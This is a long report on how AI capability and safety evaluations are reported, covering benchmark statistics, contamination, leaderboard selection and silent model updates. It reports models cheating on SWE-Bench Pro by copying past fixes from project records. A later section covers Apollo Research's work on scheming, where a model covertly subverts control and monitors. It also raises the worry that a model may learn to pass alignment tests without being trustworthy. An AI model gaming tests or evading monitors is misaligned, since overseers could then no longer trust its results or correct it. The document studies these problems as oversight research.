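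Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so usually at most 23 apply to one test. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point for each where it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report that gives the number of human experts and their qualifications earns half a point, or a full point if it also explains how the developer recruited them.

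The information has to be in the report itself. If the paper that introduced a benchmark includes human scores but the developer's report doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit. This is strict, but it saves readers from assembling the evidence from several places.

STREAM lets developers leave out dangerous details without losing points if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Companies may disagree with STREAM about what is too sensitive to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body, places in-depth methods and detailed interpretation of results in a tier for trusted networks, whereas STREAM recommends including much of that material in the public report.

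STREAM scores only the reporting, so a developer could run a useless test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. Anthropic accepts in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. But a full description at least gives other experts a chance to discover that the test is bad.

### How three reports from 2025 compared with STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them rated the reporting independently, and then all three settled disagreements. The companies' safety teams could object before the ratings were final. All three raters had helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial.

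For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test, and for eight of those, at least one report met the criterion in full. No single test came close to meeting all 16. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Two tests in the o3 report met 11 of 20 and 8 of 22. Each company could therefore improve its reporting considerably by copying what its competitors already published.

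No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's best performance, or a result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

Reed and colleagues also showed how omissions can change a reader's impression. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. One of those comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test.

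OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and the creators published their recommended version only after the o3 report came out. Still, readers of the report had no way of knowing that the easier format might mask a difference between the models.

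The three reports came out before STREAM, so their gaps don't show that anyone ignored it. They were also among the most detailed reports of their time, which suggests that other companies would have done worse.

### A shared record for every score

STREAM depends on people filling in or checking a form for each report. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, argue that evaluators have seldom adopted such forms, because filling them in duplicates work. They built a public database that is filled in automatically, as far as possible, from information others have already published.

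Each record covers the benchmark, the run and the model. The benchmark fields describe its purpose, construction, scoring and known limitations. The run fields record which organisation reported the result and whether it was the developer, an outsider or both together. They also include the prompt template, the limit on output length, whether the model used extended reasoning, and the settings that control randomness in its answers. The model fields include its release date, its size and whether its weights are available.

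Most of this information is collected automatically. A language model drafts the benchmark descriptions from catalogues and papers, and software then checks them for factual consistency. The run data comes from a community repository called Every Eval Ever, and the model data comes from public catalogues. Developers can also choose to report whether a model or benchmark is still in active use.

Every score also gets an address with up to five levels: the benchmark family, any composite index, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark, and the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5 has a reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. The score's address lists an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a smaller benchmark called MATH-500, the advanced problems in that benchmark, and accuracy as the scoring rule. This shows readers that the score covers much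 less than "MATH" implies.

The database flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results reported only by the developer, and scores that differ between sources. Ghosh and colleagues applied these checks to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none.

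When a field is empty, the developer may still have published the information in a system card that never reached the database. But readers can't easily compare results published that way, and they can rarely check a result against a second source. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

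Automatic matching can treat related model names as identical, which hides a distinction that matters for the chain of custody. The software has to recognize that "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" belong together, although "gpt-4-0613" refers to one snapshot and the others could refer to several. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the database, lets anyone report a wrong number by citing a source, and it keeps a history of corrections.

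In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking of any safety test what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, as scientists do when they discuss a paper. A complete Evaluation Card would largely answer the first question, but the developer would still have to write the argument that answers the second.

### Academic papers that generalise from old models

University researchers also make capability claims, often about "AI" in general. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large index of research for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general, although the studies tested particular models.

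Those models were usually behind the best available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. This figure is partly guesswork, because only 18.4% of the papers available in full said when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the models were still behind, but the median gap was only 3.52 points, perhaps because authors who record dates are also more careful about which model they test.

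A paper can lag behind the best available models because its authors tested an old model or chose the cheaper of two that a company sold at the same time. They may also not have reported settings that affect performance. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models, and 2.2% of the abstracts, reported whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests the small model GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and whose abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI can't diagnose patients. The study's result may be accurate, but the headline would be about systems the study didn't test.

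Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for authors that focuses on which version of a model they tested and how they set it up. It can supplement the reporting standards that medical journals already use for clinical trials. Gringras and Salahshoor want editors and reviewers to enforce the checklist, and research funders to require it and pay for access to newer models. The checklist would make the limits of a result clear, but somebody would still have to repeat the test to learn whether a better model gets a different result. The audit didn't repeat any tests, so it doesn't show how many of the conclusions were wrong.

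### Fixing the threshold before the test

A complete report can still mislead if the developer decides what the results mean after seeing them. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences limit this by pre-registering their studies. Before collecting data, they file a dated plan that states what they will measure, how they will analyze it, and what result would count against their hypothesis.

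McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of such a plan. Before testing, a developer registers with an outside body that it will treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. It chooses 60% because science undergraduates get that score on the same test, which is probably easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more will require further testing. If the model gets 65%, the developer can still argue that the danger is small, but the registration shows that it had not planned to treat that score as reassuring.

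The plan has to fix the test conditions as well as the threshold. In another of their invented examples, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and scores 63.7% with additional supporting software, a larger budget and the best of five answers. If both examples described the same test, a developer free to choose its main figure afterwards could report a score above or below 60%. A useful plan would therefore specify the model snapshot, tools, budget, number of attempts and how the team will treat faulty questions.

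Testers can still change a pre-registered plan. If they discover that ten questions have wrong answer keys, they can drop those questions, label the change, and report the scores with and without them. A registered plan would also have let readers see whether Anthropic had changed its mind about the biology test it once called too easy, and ask why.

In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a more general reason for such rules: everyone has biases and conflicts of interest, and outsiders can check whether a researcher followed a specific norm much more easily than whether the researcher is honest. As a small example, Gringras and Salahshoor registered their hypotheses for *Frontier Lag* and report that the data did not support one of them.

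Pre-registration is weaker when the developer controls the whole process. The developer can register a threshold so generous that no model would cross it, or run the test privately and register its plan after seeing the results. An outside body would prevent this early testing if it withheld the questions until the developer had registered its plan. A bad threshold is harder to prevent, but critics can at least attack it before the result is known.

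### Whether claims or evidence should come first

All these formats work only if someone has made a claim precise enough to test. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators, with access close to that of employees, centre their assessments on trying to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims.

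Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) followed a day later with four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently if it wants to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke the model suggest that it has no tendency towards subversion.
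- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

This is far more specific than announcing that a model is safe, so an evaluator knows where to look. A single logged attempt would refute the claim that the model never tried, but finding no attempts would support it only if the monitors work, so the evaluator has to test them too. The claim about strong tests is less precise, because experts could disagree about what counts as strong.

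Five days before Apollo published its principles, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification is premature. She thinks outside verification is valuable, but that what companies say about losing control of AI is too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

Cotra's second objection would remain even if the claims were clearer. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model trustworthy or taught it to do well on such tests. This is a particular problem for Apollo's claim about strong tests, because an evaluator could confirm every score and still not know whether the model has this tendency.

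Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to begin by producing much more evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risk and look for ways to test them, without waiting for a company to make a claim. Competitors could then try one another's methods. Independent scientists could reach their own conclusions and judge how well the investigators had done their job, which is difficult when an evaluator publishes only a verdict. Cotra admits that this has limits. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code, and readers still have to trust that investigators aren't lying.

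Apollo's approach is for a developer to commit to definite claims first, so that evaluators have something to check. Cotra would first find out what is happening and which measurements are meaningful, so that companies can later agree on standards worth enforcing. The better order depends on the subject. Asking a developer to document that M answered 400 of 500 questions correctly requires no new science. McCaslin and colleagues began with chemical and biological risks partly because experts seemed to agree more about thresholds there than in many other fields. Cotra has the stronger case for loss of control, where agreement on methods is weakest.

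The two approaches may differ less in practice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announces a four-month project inside OpenAI, restates the four claims as questions, such as whether training encourages subversion and whether subversion occurs during internal use. Evaluators can start investigating these questions before anyone has agreed on what evidence would be enough to call a model safe.

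## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Benchmark scores are the main evidence for most capability claims. Even if a developer documents every setting behind a score, as formats like STREAM require, the score may be too high or have little to do with the work customers need done. Problems can arise at every step between the model's raw answers and the announced score.

### From raw answers to a percentage

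Suppose the developer of Model M runs it once on each of the 500 tasks in benchmark B. Some answers may never arrive because a server times out or the model reaches its length limit. The developer has to decide whether to repeat those tasks, drop them or mark them wrong. When the research group Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the API kept failing on 21 of 290 problems, and Epoch marked all 21 wrong. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch also raised every model's token limit tenfold in November 2025 because newer models kept running out. Scores from before and after that change aren't strictly comparable.

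Extra attempts also raise the score. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the older model GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but eight (17%) counting those solved in either run.

Epoch's scores for OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini differed from OpenAI's own. Epoch had not taken part in OpenAI's tests, so it could only guess why. It suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or more computation, or run a different subset of the problems (180 instead of 290).

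### How much of a score is luck

The 500 tasks in B are a sample of the similar tasks someone could have written, and another 500 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If a model gets a share p of n tasks right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so M's score is 80% give or take 3.5 points.

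If two models each score around 80% and their errors are independent, one has to lead by about five points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Testers can detect smaller differences by comparing the models question by question, since an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores.

Small benchmarks are much less precise. AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has 30 problems, so the 95% margin around a score of 80% is about ±14 points. Averaging many runs of the model reduces the effect of randomness in its answers, but it doesn't make up for having only 30 problems. Readers also need to check whether a published margin is a standard error or a 95% interval. Epoch reported 19% (±6%) for Gemini 3 Pro on 48 FrontierMath problems. The ±6% is one standard error, so the 95% interval is about twice as wide.

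The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If B's 500 tasks came from only a dozen software projects, a model familiar with one project would tend to do well on all the tasks from that project, and the true margin would be wider than 3.5 points.

### Picking the best of several variants

Developers usually finish training with several versions of a model. Suppose ten versions are equally able, and each would get 80% on an endless supply of tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, their scores will scatter around 80%. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be on average about 1.54 standard errors, or 2.8 points, too high. The developer can then announce nearly 83% for a model that is no better than the other nine.

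Variants of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together, and reporting the best score inflates the result less than it would if the scores were independent. With a correlation of 0.75 between the scores, for example, the expected inflation is half as large, about 1.4 points. The developer can remove this bias by retesting the top-scoring variant on fresh tasks, where its score should fall back to about 80% on average.

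A 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models, centred on selection. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

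Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that the Arena let some developers test many unreleased model variants in private and publish a score only for the one they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena.

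"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment on Chatbot Arena that measured how much a developer can gain by submitting several variants of a model and publishing only the best score. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. It was right that the gap was ordinary noise. With margins of about 21 points either way, two copies of the same model should differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that can submit both copies and publish the higher score benefits from this noise.

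The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. LMArena estimated it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in. The much larger figures from Singh and colleagues come from a simulation and are inconsistent. In one passage, 10 variants gain about 100 points, while in another, 20 variants gain about 50. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena's estimate is more believable for the effect of luck alone.

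But variants also differ in ability, and LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That depends on whether the answers that win votes are also the ones customers need. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

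LMArena said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. This addresses the risk that the chosen variant scored well by luck, but it leaves the other variants' scores unpublished. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, complained that LMArena's first public reply ignored this point. He thought the unpublished scores would have helped people see how well companies were doing at building useful models. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, but its planned changes did not include this.

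### Faulty graders and questions seen in training

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding ability that it had published in August 2024. Each of the 500 tasks comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. The model's fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

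OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The company audited 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4%. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another, the description covers one bug but the tests check for three.

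The auditors chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

A model that has seen the answers can pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from the Django project, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning before answering, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

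OpenAI then tested three models for contamination, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each task, GPT-5 questioned each model over 15 turns to draw out anything it had memorized. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked its questions for leaks. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. The results show that all three had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this had added to their scores.

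OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Reviewers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, while a separate team of engineers counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an earlier audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

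The best models had nonetheless reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. Some models also cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

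The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4, though its test included the same broken tasks.

### Who can see the questions

One remedy for contamination is to keep the questions private, but someone has to pay for writing them. OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath. Epoch did not mention this when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose it. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing that o3 had scored 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

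Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Most other developers could see only 12 sample problems, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Outsiders cannot check this. Even without training on the questions, a developer that has them can gain an advantage by trying many model variants and prompts on the real test and keeping whatever works best.

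Epoch promised that in future it would tell contributors and the public about funding and access from the start, and its results pages now carry a notice about OpenAI's access. For Tier 4, a later and harder set of problems, it withheld from OpenAI the questions and solutions for 20 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across its two runs, five from the 20 that OpenAI had never seen and three from the 28 that it had. Memorised answers would have produced the opposite pattern, although eight problems are too few to be conclusive. For a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page offers paid access to the programs that check solutions, and commits to granting it uniformly and to no one exclusively.

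Few people can check private benchmark questions for mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the set. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes. Scores went up, but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version was therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

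### Which benchmarks developers advertise

A developer can also choose which benchmarks to put in an announcement. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek studied these choices in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They collected 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 prominent developers in the United States, Europe and China, and recorded every benchmark in each main announcement. They left out system cards and research papers because they wanted to know what companies tell the general public.

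The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in a single release. Even AIME 2025, the most popular, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A customer comparing two new models will therefore often find that their developers reported scores on different tests.

Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but developers presented it as a coding benchmark in only 53.7% of announcements. In others, they classified it as a test of reasoning or of the ability to act as an agent. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, including ten by OpenAI. None of the 231 benchmarks covered safety or bias, which developers usually leave to system cards.

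Developers kept citing Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, despite known errors in its answers. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the announcements came after that report.

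Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison. The data fit that conclusion, but they don't show that anyone hid a bad result. Developers also have good reasons to change tests, such as when models start doing new kinds of work or an old test becomes too easy. The study covers one year, and a single author categorized the benchmarks, although the others reviewed the categories. It also treats SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark, while OpenAI dates it to August 2024, so its figures on how quickly developers adopt new tests need some caution.

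### When a score supports a claim about real work

Many highlighted benchmarks are narrower than the claims they appear beside. Baack and colleagues class GPQA Diamond as a test of general knowledge, but its questions cover only chemistry, physics and biology. Its creators wanted to study how people can supervise AI on questions that are hard to check. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer difficult science questions. A developer claiming that the model can do a scientist's job would also need evidence about the rest of the job.

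Researchers call this the problem of validity, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. For a score to support a claim about real work, the tasks have to be a fair sample of that work, and the scorer has to accept the answers a customer would accept. The model also has to have the same tools, time and help in the test as it will have in use. SWE-bench Verified seems to do well on the first two conditions, because its tasks come from real projects and its tests come from those projects' own fixes.

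For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes and decide whether they would accept each one. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code.

Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. If reviewers approved 34% of a model's changes, for example, the model scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. The models' average scores were 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests.

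Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while some broke other code or failed to fix the original problem. Untidy code that works may be good enough for a customer who wants a quick repair, but not for a project that volunteers must maintain for years. GPT-5 had considerably more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models, so the choice of standard can affect both each model's score and how the models compare.

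OpenAI had found that the tests reject some good code, and METR found that they accept some code that maintainers don't want. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different answers. METR also looked for good code that the tests had rejected, and found it in one of 27 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere up to about 19%, so this result is consistent with OpenAI's 16%.

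METR's result does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Much of its improvement over its predecessor was in code quality, so the gap may well be smaller for current models.

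The developer of Model M could find out by repeating the exercise. If B were a coding benchmark, the developer could give maintainers a random sample of 100 of M's changes that had passed the tests, mixed with changes written by people, and publish the share of M's changes they accepted. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, small enough to tell whether maintainers would accept nearly all of M's passing code or only half of it. A customer would still need to know that M was the system on sale.

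## Whether the tested system is the one people use

A customer who requests Model M may get the snapshot that scored 80% on benchmark B, a later snapshot, or a cheaper substitute, and usually can't tell which from one answer.

### How a system changes while its name stays the same

A company can replace a model's weights without changing the model's name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat", which DeepSeek has offered since May 2024, through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Google and Anthropic also offer names that switch to newer versions automatically, which suits customers who always want the latest model.

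A company that sells access to another developer's model can run the same weights at lower numerical precision, a practice called quantization. Storing each weight in four or eight bits instead of sixteen saves memory and money, but the rounding can make the model less capable. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format. Groq sells access to the same model without disclosing the precision.

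A company can also change a system without changing the model's weights. It can edit the system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), adjust its filters, change the tools the model can use, or route some requests to a different model. On three occasions in 2025, X users received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer blamed two of these changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Systems can also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

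The same name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while Amazon planned to keep offering it until September.

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the company does not disclose. DeepSeek's ten releases were not silent by that definition, because DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, but a customer who never read the notes would still have been using a different model.

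### What outsiders can confirm from public documents

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions about topics including version names, change logs, retirement of old models and safety reports. They also scored seven hosting services, which run models for customers, and added four questions for them. One rater did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score, but did not independently rescore the companies.

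The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most with 23, and Meta the fewest with 8, although parts of Meta's API were behind a waiting list during the study. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a date or version | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
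| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that general names currently point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to trace an API response to the evaluation of that system | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports safety scores by category for systems called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but it does not specify which of the API's dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. If an auditor tests that snapshot and gets a worse result, the cause could be a mistake by OpenAI, a later change or a difference between the snapshot and the system OpenAI tested. The auditor also can't establish which rules applied during the original test, because OpenAI's usage policy covers the whole service.

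Naming the tested snapshot would only partly establish whether it is the system people use. The API's reply includes a model name, but the company fills in that field. No public evidence confirms that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the name match those in the evaluation.

Anthropic came closest to identifying exactly what it tested. It wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had evaluated the final released snapshot, and it uses fixed identifiers for recent models. But some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is sensible for finding out how dangerous a model could be, but it doesn't measure the released product.

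Consumer chatbots are even harder to check. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using, so a journalist who tests the chatbot can't assume that business customers get the same system.

The study measures what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company secretly swapped its model. The study does show that honest developers currently have no public way to prove they didn't.

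Replicate, one of the hosting services, already provides part of a solution. It identifies each deployed model by a content hash, a short string computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so an evaluator can publish the hash along with a score, and a customer can later request that exact version. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the link is missing because of what companies choose to expose, not because it is technically impossible.

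However, the customer sees the hash but not the files, so Replicate could in principle display one hash and run something else. Ruling that out requires the methods in the next section, "Cryptographic and hardware proof of which model was run". A hash of the weights alone would also stay the same if the filters or prompts changed.

### Detecting a change from the answers

Outsiders can look for changes without the company's help by comparing a collection of answers from the suspect service with one from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights, the developer's official API, or the same service at an earlier date. Because a language model's output is partly random, two different answers to the same question don't show that the system has changed. A two-sample test assesses whether the collections differ by more than chance would explain.

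Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If P is the reference and Q the suspect service, then

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two separate answers from P, and q and q′ are two from Q. The function k measures how similar two answers are, and E means the average over many pairs. In words, the discrepancy is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between P and Q. (Some statisticians use the same name for the square root of this quantity.)

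Suppose the prompt asks for either A or B, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference picks A 80% of the time, while the suspect service picks A 50% of the time. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.50 for two answers from the suspect service, and also 0.50 for one answer from each. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. It would be zero if both services picked A equally often.

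Longer answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. To check whether a discrepancy between two services is larger than chance would explain, a tester can pool the answers from both, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate the discrepancy each time. If the original discrepancy is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, the tester concludes that the services differ.

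In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test caught about three-quarters of the altered models (median power 77.4%). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that nine companies offered for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Liang disclosed in the paper that he was a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed.

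These services and models are long out of date, but the method still applies. A service it flags is different but not necessarily worse, because on a coding test, larger discrepancies correlated only moderately with larger gaps in accuracy.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) later described a much cheaper way to monitor services in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, using the probabilities that some APIs return for the next token. They sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and compared the average probabilities over time. In controlled tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

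The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with open weights. Roughly four-fifths of the services ran such models, so this is weak evidence that companies change open models more often. None of OpenAI's 19 services showed a change. When asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The 37 changes are unconfirmed, and some may have been changes in hardware or software with little effect on customers. The method also needs an API that reports probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, had one.

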